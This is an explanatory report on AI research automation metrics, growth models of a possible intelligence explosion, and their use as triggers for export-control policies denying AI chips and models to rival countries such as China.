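# Measures of AI research automation as a trigger for denying advanced AI to rival countries

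## Denial strategy and the automation of AI research

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do work involved in developing new AI systems. A denial strategy is a state policy of preventing rival countries from getting chips, computing access, models or know-how. Some strategists now argue that once AI speeds up AI research enough, the leading country's advantage will become self-reinforcing, and that the technology should be withheld from rivals at that point.

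To act on that argument, a government would have to know when AI research had been automated enough. AI companies already publish numbers that seem suited to this, such as the share of their code that AI writes or how much more their researchers get done with AI. A government that tied its policy to one of these numbers would be using it as a trigger, a measured value at which policy is supposed to change.

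### How developers make a frontier model

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the research behind frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day, into four stages. First, researchers come up with ideas, such as a change to the training method that might make a model better at mathematics, and rank them. Second, they design experiments to test the ideas, which mostly means writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. Third, they run the experiments. A small one can be as simple as starting a program, but for a large one staff have to spread the work over many machines and watch for failures. Finally, they analyse the results, which gives them new ideas to test. Ideas that survive testing go into the large training run that produces the model.

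*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It divides the work of AI research between research engineers, who write code, fix bugs, build datasets and keep experiments from crashing, and research scientists, who choose hypotheses, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. At the time of the workshop, AI seemed most useful to the engineers, especially for coding.

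Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test that its staff repeat with every new Claude model. They give the model code that trains a small AI system and ask it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic acknowledges that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the result doesn't mean that real training got 52 times faster. The rise from 3 to 52 is still informative because the test was the same.

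Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents (models that work through a task on their own, writing and running code) the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

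People still matter most in choosing what to do. Anthropic's staff took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had gone on a detour, and had various models suggest a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

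OpenAI reports a similar division of labour. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, high-level planning made up only a small part of the agents' work, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed needed at least one human intervention. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that by November the agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They were good at monitoring training runs but failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished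 models.

### What a government can deny

The opposite of denial is a diffusion strategy, a state policy of selling or spreading the same technology abroad to gain revenue, influence or dependence. A government that prefers denial has five main things to hold back:

- Chips are the specialised processors on which developers train and run models, and controls on them usually extend to the machines that make them.
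- Rented computing lets a company use chips in someone else's data centre, often in a third country, without importing any.
- Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has a copy of them (and enough chips) can run the model.
- Model access means using a model over the internet while the weights stay with the developer.
- Research secrets are the methods that let a developer get a better model out of the same chips.

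Some of these are much easier to hold back than others. Chips are physical goods from a few suppliers, and Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a US Senate committee, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Until recently, renting computing power was a way around the controls. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia, because US export law covered chip sales but not remote use. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting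 GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Access to a model can also leak its capabilities, because a company that can query the model can train its own on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Since September 2025 it has refused service to companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they are based. An article in Lawfare doubts the whole approach, arguing that nobody can physically contain a commercial model the way states contain enriched uranium.

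In practice governments mix denial and diffusion, which conflict only when they apply to the same technology and the same recipient. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced the rule on rented computing, it also said the United States was committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology. The Trump administration has allowed conditional chip sales to approved customers in China under revenue-sharing arrangements, which The Cipher Brief described as a bet on keeping some leverage through controlled access. Anthropic wants China cut off but also wants America to export its AI widely.

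### Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

Recursive self-improvement, in the broad sense of AI helping to build better AI, is already under way at the large developers. Full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human work, has not happened yet.

The idea is much older than the companies. The statistician I. J. Good gave a version of it in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), where he suggested that once a machine is good enough, people can use it to design a better one. The classic statement is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines,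 and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Good assumed a machine that already beats people at everything, so he did not have to ask what happens while people still do part of the work. People still do part of it today, and this may slow the whole process. Good was also writing about machines and humanity, and the strategists who use his idea today have had to add rival countries to it.

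### Three claims in one argument

For a government, the main question is whether research automation passes a point after which the leader pulls away by itself, and whether a number can mark that point. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group note by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds dated 2 December 2026, identifies the fundamental question behind US technology controls as whether full recursive self-improvement gives the frontrunner a decisive lead or takes effect gradually. It places Anthropic and many "tech hawks" on one side, urging the United States to use its computing lead while it lasts. It places Jensen Huang, who led the chip designer Nvidia until November, and others on the other side. They see recursive self-improvement as a normal step in AI development and would rather keep China dependent on American computing. The note also models the computing gap under each policy.

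The case for a trigger joins three claims, and each could be true without the next:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. The speed-up compounds, because faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again.
3. The compounding favours one country, whose lead therefore grows.

The leading developers say openly that AI speeds up their research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The size of the effect is harder to determine. Toner and colleagues point to a study in which AI tools slowed software developers down.

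A large speed-up in AI research does not necessarily compound. If AI tools doubled the pace of research and then stopped improving, progress would run twice as fast but would not keep accelerating. For compounding, each improvement has to bring the next one sooner, even as the easy improvements run out. The experts at the Georgetown workshop could not agree on whether this will happen. Some expected a runaway process, while others thought that progress would level off early or that people would keep finding new kinds of necessary work that AI could not yet do. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data may not settle the dispute, since each camp can explain away the evidence against it, and this makes a trigger harder to design. When a model struggles with a simple task, for example, one camp concludes that progress has reached a limit, while the other expects better software to fix the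 problem next year.

Compounding alone does not extend one country's lead over another. If a follower starts the same process six months after the leader and runs it just as fast, it stays six months behind. A self-reinforcing lead makes the leader improve faster than the follower, so the lead grows without further outside advantage. The usual explanation for how that could happen is computing power. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expects computing advantages to produce a "self-reinforcing cycle" that makes it increasingly hard for other nations to close the gap. Anthropic's policy paper explains that more computing allows more experiments, which turn up better methods, and that this loop speeds up as models take over the research. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that automated researchers themselves run on chips, so the country with more chips also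 has more researchers.

Developers that are behind have ways of keeping up, though, and Chinese developers are also trying to automate AI research. The developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. The Lawfare article argues that the gap with China narrowed over three years of chip restrictions, and that denial may have caused this by forcing China to build its own cheaper technology. Anthropic agrees that Chinese developers have stayed close, but attributes this to smuggled chips, rented computing and distillation. Stricter denial would widen the gap if Anthropic is right, but might well narrow it further if the Lawfare article is.

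### From code to researcher to overall pace

There are three types of measures of research automation. The first is the share of code and research work that AI does. The second estimates researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises researchers' effective output, as if they worked that many times faster. The third tracks how quickly the models improve. Dividing the current pace by the pace before AI contributed much to research gives the overall acceleration.

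Anthropic's June 2026 figures include all three kinds. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and in the second quarter the typical engineer added 8 times as much code a day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much as they would without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The length of the tasks that models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously.

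These numbers cover different periods and measure different things, so the ratios between them are not meaningful. But they get smaller from code to researcher to overall pace because gains at each step carry over only partly to the next. Lines of code measure quantity, and writing code is only part of a researcher's job. If coding takes up 40% of a project and AI cuts that time to nothing, the project still takes 60% as long as before, so it goes only about 1.7 times faster even though AI wrote all the code. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law: the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole.

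Speeding up individual researchers also does not necessarily speed up overall progress by the same amount, because researchers wait for chips, for experiments to finish and for colleagues to check their work. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. Models improve partly because developers buy more chips, so faster overall progress does not show that AI caused the speedup.

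Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported that OpenAI's agents now do about three days of work for every day that a human researcher does. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August 2026, but the available computing had grown substantially too, which, as eWeek noted, makes it difficult to isolate what the agents contributed. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such figures. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), sorts its measures into inputs, process and outputs. The outputs include lines of code, experiments and a capability index, which combines many tests into one score to compare models over time. The difference between these outputs matters to a government weighing denial, because only the index measures the models, while code and experiments are steps towards better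 ones.

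## When faster AI research feeds on itself

Whether the speed-up in AI research compounds depends on two opposing effects. Better AI adds to the research workforce, but every improvement uses up an idea, and the next one usually takes more work to find. Economists model this with a standard equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for whole economies, and most published work on an intelligence explosion uses some version of it.

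### The growth model

Let A stand for software efficiency, meaning how much AI a developer can get out of a given amount of computing power. If new methods let a developer train an equally good model with half the computing power, A has doubled. Let E stand for research input, the amount of research work going on at one time. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, an analysis by a research group that tracks trends in AI, relates them like this:

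growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

The constant θ only sets the scale. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate from the same researchers halves each time A doubles. Some improvements work only once, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicate text from training data.

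Until recently, people did nearly all the research, and E grew because companies hired more researchers. Progress stayed roughly steady, so the rise in E^λ was cancelling the fall in A^(−β). This happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as E. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Researchers can estimate r by dividing the historical growth rate of software efficiency by that of research input.

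Now suppose AI takes over all the research and runs on a fixed number of chips. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of E gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, and the growth rate rises as A rises because each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant.

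With β set to 1, and a first doubling that takes six months, the three cases look like this:

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling of A, compared with the last | 13% shorter | the same | 23% longer |
| Time for two doublings | 11 months | 12 months | 13 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 35 months | 60 months | 15 years |

The difference between the cases is only a couple of months after two doublings of software efficiency, but it is very large after ten, when software is about 1,000 times more efficient.

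In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) work through a faster case. They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

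That timetable depends on the size of the two exponents as well as their ratio. Halving both leaves r at about 1.4 but delays the tenfold pace to about 32 months. Ho and Whitfill warn that there is too little data to estimate the exponents separately, and they consider a λ above 1 unrealistic because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles what they achieve.

The model also breaks down if taken too far. At r = 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into less than four years, which is impossible. After only five doublings, A is doubling every three months, but some work has to happen in sequence, and large training runs can take three months or more. Developers could get around this for a while by repeatedly improving one model after its main training run, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that can go. Software efficiency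 also has a limit. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning, which leaves room for about 13 doublings.

Another weakness is that the model treats research as a quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If the assumption is wrong, smarter AI systems could matter more than the model allows for, and extra copies of the same system could matter less.

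### Adding experiment compute

So far research has needed only labour. Real researchers also need experiment compute, the computing power for testing their ideas, and faster thinking doesn't produce more chips. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt combines the two like this:

research input = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

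With this formula, researchers who work four times as fast on the same chips make progress only a little over twice as fast.

The formula also raises the value of r needed for growth to speed up. If AI supplies the labour and experiment compute stays fixed, research input rises only as A^0.55, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(0.55λ−β). Growth then speeds up only if 0.55 × r exceeds 1, so r must be above about 1.8. The accelerating case in the table, r = 1.2, now slows down, with each doubling taking about 27% longer than the last. Greenblatt thinks labour exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 are also somewhat plausible, which would put the threshold at about 1.4 and 3.3 respectively.

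Ho and Whitfill set it at 3. They reason that an input's exponent should roughly match its share of research spending. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute. After some adjustments, Ho and Whitfill give compute two thirds of the total and labour one third. All their estimates of r fall below 1 when multiplied by one third.

Some published values of r already include this correction, though, and applying it again would count compute bottlenecks twice. Forethought's estimates, for example, are adjusted for these bottlenecks and should be compared with 1. Anyone using r as evidence first has to check whether the value includes the correction.

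### Can AI labour replace experiments?

Under Greenblatt's formula, adding more AI researchers could speed up progress on the same chips without limit. Sceptics object that researchers must eventually test their ideas on real hardware, and that no amount of thinking can replace those tests.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Greenblatt's formula is the case σ = 1. Labour and compute replace each other easily when σ is above 1, but below 1 they are complements, and the scarce input limits how much research can speed up. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works out an example equivalent to σ of about 0.83. Without more chips, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would then speed up software progress only about 30 times.

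Near such a ceiling, extra AI labour adds almost nothing while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows again even if r is high. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if σ is below 1, an explosion on fixed compute is possible only if ideas get easier to find over time. They consider this implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

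Small speed-ups provide very little evidence about whether the ceiling exists. If labour and compute have equal weight and labour becomes four times as productive, research input doubles when σ is 1 and grows by a factor of 1.9 when σ is 0.83. If labour becomes 1,000 times as productive, research input grows by a factor of about 32 when σ is 1 and about 10 when σ is 0.83. Greenblatt trusts his formula only for increases of less than about 30 times.

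Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from what companies bought. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so if computing and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have bought a lot more computing per researcher. Whitfill and Wu's data cover 27 company-years from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic calculation gives σ = 2.58, which means labour can easily replace computing.

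They then repeated the calculation, assuming that only experiments close to the size of a frontier model are useful. Those experiments have become more expensive, because frontier models have grown faster than the price of computing has fallen. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

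The data are not good enough to decide between these results. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute by company and year, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't matter if it stayed constant, but they acknowledge that their second result could be badly wrong if it changed. They say all their checks gave similar results, but in one check, which priced compute differently, the estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold.

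It is still disputed whether small experiments can show what will work in a large model. Researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs, and Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve the method. AI researchers might also choose their experiments more carefully, or find improvements that need no experiments. But to remove the ceiling, extrapolation would have to keep improving as frontier models grew. More efficient software doesn't help by itself either, because it reduces the computing power needed for the experiments and the frontier model in the same proportion. Some improvements also show their full value only at scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones.

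### Published estimates of r

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Whenever volunteers propose a change, the project tests it and records how much stronger the engine becomes. Epoch AI used the number of tests as research input and converted the gains in strength into equivalent computing time, which gave an r of 0.83. It puts more weight on this estimate than on those for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software. The median estimates for those four fields were above 1, but each relied on a single average growth rate for efficiency, and none was statistically significant.

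Later estimates cover AI more directly. Ho and Whitfill counted research papers. Tadepalli compared growth in the efficiency of running models (about 2.5-fold a year) with growth in AI companies' staff (about 2.4-fold a year). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) counts staff and compute together as research input and assumes that both this input and software efficiency triple each year.

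| Source | Field | Central r | Range | Experiment compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | not separated out |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | not yet corrected for |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | not yet corrected for |
| Forethought | AI software | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | already corrected for |
| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | left out |
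| Cunningham and colleagues | AI algorithms | about 1 | none given | counted as an input |

An earlier Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put r between 1 and 4, according to Tadepalli's comparison of the literature. Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025) uses 1.25 for software by default. All of these values are high compared with those for other research. Epoch AI cites about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole.

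Only the language-model estimate exceeds the 1.8 that Greenblatt's exponents require, and only slightly. Ho and Whitfill's own correction lowers that estimate to about 0.6.

Estimates of r could be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, and some of what looks like better software may have come from more chips, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's main training run, which would make them too low. AI companies borrow ideas from universities, where research input probably grew more slowly, so counting that input would raise r.

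The estimates measure different kinds of efficiency. Many use training efficiency, although the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it runs finished models. The ranges are also hard for a government to act on, because the threshold between compounding and fading progress falls near the middle of nearly every one. I see no way to conclude confidently from these numbers that AI research has or has not started feeding on itself.

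### Why partial automation can speed research up only once

The calculations so far assume that AI supplies all the research labour. While people still do part of it, a speed-up may not last. If AI tools doubled the pace of research and then stopped improving, the pace would slow again, because researchers would use up ideas twice as fast while hiring continued at its old rate. With λ and β both at 1, and with the yearly tripling that Cunningham and colleagues assume, the pace falls to 1.5 times normal after about four and a half months and to 1.1 times after about a year and a half. The software stays twice as efficient as it would otherwise have been, but it no longer improves faster than normal.

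Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes the same point about real developers. Unless they build up compute faster, researcher uplift has to keep growing just to sustain a faster pace. Cotra thinks that uplift may well keep growing, because better models will speed researchers up further, and that the acceleration could then compound very quickly.

Tadepalli works out what compounding would take while people still do some of the work. The model divides AI research into many tasks and separates capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work that a given number of chips can do on those tasks. Compounding needs both to improve, and each has its own version of r that must exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same chips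 are spread over more tasks, and the total supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

For efficiency, that is the 1.07 in the table. For capability, Tadepalli uses the length of the tasks that models can complete. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, this length has been doubling about every four months. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that people still have to do. This gives returns of 3.45 for capability, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

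When Tadepalli varied all the inputs in a simulation, both conditions held in 49% of the runs. That figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and the model leaves out experiment compute, so it is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency returns are so close to 1 that even a small allowance for compute would push them below it. The more useful result is that efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the runs. Companies mostly publish figures on how much of the work AI can do, which is closer to capability, so those figures could look dramatic even while the efficiency condition fails.

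AI may also help with only some parts of model development, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to cause temporary "growth spurts". If two processes each use half of a developer's computing power and AI improves only one of them, total efficiency can at most double. Making training code run faster, which Anthropic uses as a test, also has a limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

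Forethought therefore estimates the initial speed-up and any later acceleration separately. It expects full automation of AI research to make software progress between 2 and 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8, and gives about a 60% chance that progress then accelerates further, at least at first. A large initial speed-up could still fade afterwards.

### How to tell the two apart

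METR recently estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, which could be either a one-time speed-up or the start of compounding. If progress is compounding, each further gain of the same size in software efficiency will take less time than the last, even after allowing for growth in staff and compute, whereas after a one-time speed-up such gains will start taking longer again.

This is simple in principle but slow to observe. At r = 1.2, software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles, which takes about 17 months if the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each doubling takes only 13% less time than the last, which is hard to detect when, as Tadepalli notes, published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. Much of the acceleration would already have happened by the time the trend was clear.

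The source of the extra research labour also matters. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, a figure Cunningham and colleagues cite. A share cannot exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less, and OpenAI cannot repeat the increase. Any acceleration from moving chips to this work is a one-time gain, even if it lasts for several model generations.

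Cunningham and colleagues propose tracking how much each improvement in AI raises research productivity. They measure improvement with a capability index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By their rough calculation, AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's staff went from little measurable benefit from AI to a reported fourfold increase in productivity. That is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

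But the return per point seems to be rising. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff now informally report an uplift of about 12 times. A rise from 4 to 12 times would meet the 15% threshold if the models gained no more than about seven points over the same period. Even then, the comparison would overstate AI's contribution, because researchers' labour is only one input to research.

Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they discover, which would show directly how far labour can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

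## Measuring how much AI speeds up researchers

Several of the calculations above start from a figure for researcher uplift, such as the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026 or the more recent informal figure of twelvefold. This figure compares what people achieve with AI to what they would have achieved without it, which nobody can observe directly. Evaluators can estimate what people would have achieved without AI by forbidding its use on randomly chosen tasks, asking people to imagine having worked without it, or estimating how long a finished piece of work would have taken by hand.

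### Faster researchers and extra colleagues

A "fourfold gain" can mean several things. Greenblatt distinguishes serial from parallel uplift. A company's serial uplift is 4 if it would be just as well off with no AI but with employees who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Its parallel uplift is 4 if it would be just as well off with no AI but with four times as many employees, equally skilled and familiar with the company.

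Serial uplift is worth much more than parallel uplift of the same size. Suppose a project has four week-long steps, each of which depends on the result of the last. Someone who works four times as fast finishes in a week. Four people at normal speed may still need four weeks, although they could run four projects at once. Extra researchers also duplicate each other's work. If λ in the growth model is 0.5, four times as many researchers achieve only as much as the original team working twice as fast.

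The calculations in the last section require the serial speedup, which is how much faster a single project gets done. But a researcher who has several AI agents working on separate projects has gained something closer to extra colleagues, and could truthfully report four times the output even though no single project finishes any sooner.

People also change what they work on when AI speeds up some tasks. METR (2026) imagines a software engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. Each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer produces four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer, who still splits the day equally, produces four documents and eight pull requests.

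With AI, the old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33. Without AI, the new day's work would take twelve hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.5. The gain in value is between these two figures, depending on how well extra pull requests make up for a shortage of documents. METR also works out a case in which a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI. The table uses METR's example value formula, the square root of documents times pull requests.

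| AI makes pull requests | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 5 times faster | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3 |

As AI gets better at particular tasks, estimates of how much it speeds up researchers depend more on which tasks people have in mind. METR's staff use the term "Cadillac task" for a job that someone does only because AI has made it easy. Anthropic describes an example that may partly fit. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic lists them as work that would not have happened otherwise, so the four years do not count as time saved.

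### METR's trial of early 2025

Randomised trials avoid much of this confusion because the experimenters can fix the tasks in advance. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks took about two hours each. The developers predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

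The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts had predicted larger savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

Becker and colleagues checked 21 possible explanations and found evidence that five contributed to the slowdown. They stress that many of these were specific to the setting, in which people who knew a large project very well had to meet its high coding standards. The trial also used tools that are now far out of date, so a government can learn almost nothing from it about uplift in late 2026.

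The gap between what the developers believed and what happened is more relevant today. They believed they took 20% less time, which would mean working 1.25 times as fast, but they took 19% longer, which means working only 0.84 times as fast. They overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overstated theirs by the same factor in March, their reported fourfold gain was really about 2.7-fold. There is no particular reason to expect the same factor for different people with much better tools, but it gives an idea of how large the error can be.

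### Why the follow-up failed

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference, and METR doesn't trust either result as a measure of the real effect.

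METR's study ran into trouble because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join because the study would forbid AI on half of their tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer reported avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

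Holding back even a few such tasks can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each by hand, and AI saves a tenth of that time. The last takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI cuts the total for all ten from 38 hours to about 18, or by roughly half. If the developer leaves out the last task, the trial records a saving of only 10%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. The selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error. But the missing developers were probably the heaviest users of AI, and they are the ones most like staff at AI companies.

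Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip had ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the method as "now unreliable".

METR has considered several ways to fix its trials. It could run shorter, more intense trials at higher pay, so that more people would accept the rules. It could give everyone the same tasks, though the results would be less representative of their real work. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would stop developers from holding back the tasks that AI helps with most, but even more of them would refuse to join, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect.

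Even with these repairs, working without AI becomes more expensive as AI improves. At $50 an hour, METR would pay $100 for a task that takes 2 hours with AI and $1,000 for the same task if it takes 20 hours by hand. For an AI company, the main harm would be delayed research, and a company in a close race has little reason to accept the delay. No one seems to have published a trial of this kind on researchers at a frontier developer. METR's participants were software developers, whose work is more like that of research engineers than that of the scientists who choose the experiments.

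### What people report

Surveys are much cheaper than experiments, and they can include people who would refuse to give up AI for a study. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2, depending on the question's wording. METR had expected this gap, because people take on less valuable tasks when AI makes those tasks quick.

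Two of the value questions come close to Greenblatt's distinction. In one, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed to deliver last month's value without AI. In the other, they estimated how many copies of themselves, also without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. Because people working in parallel get in each other's way, the number of copies should be larger than the number of months. METR found no clear sign of this in the answers. If people don't separate the two ideas when asked about each, a single-question poll is unlikely to show which one they meant.

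There are also signs that respondents overestimated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR weakly favours the explanation that they had corrected for the usual overestimate, though they may have overcorrected, or may do work in which AI helps less. METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the public output of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

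The sample was not representative either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and many of the other respondents came from its staff and their contacts. METR also asked how much pay people would give up to keep AI for a month, as a rough check on their answers, and the median was 29% of their salary. METR regards this as weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the value of faster work.

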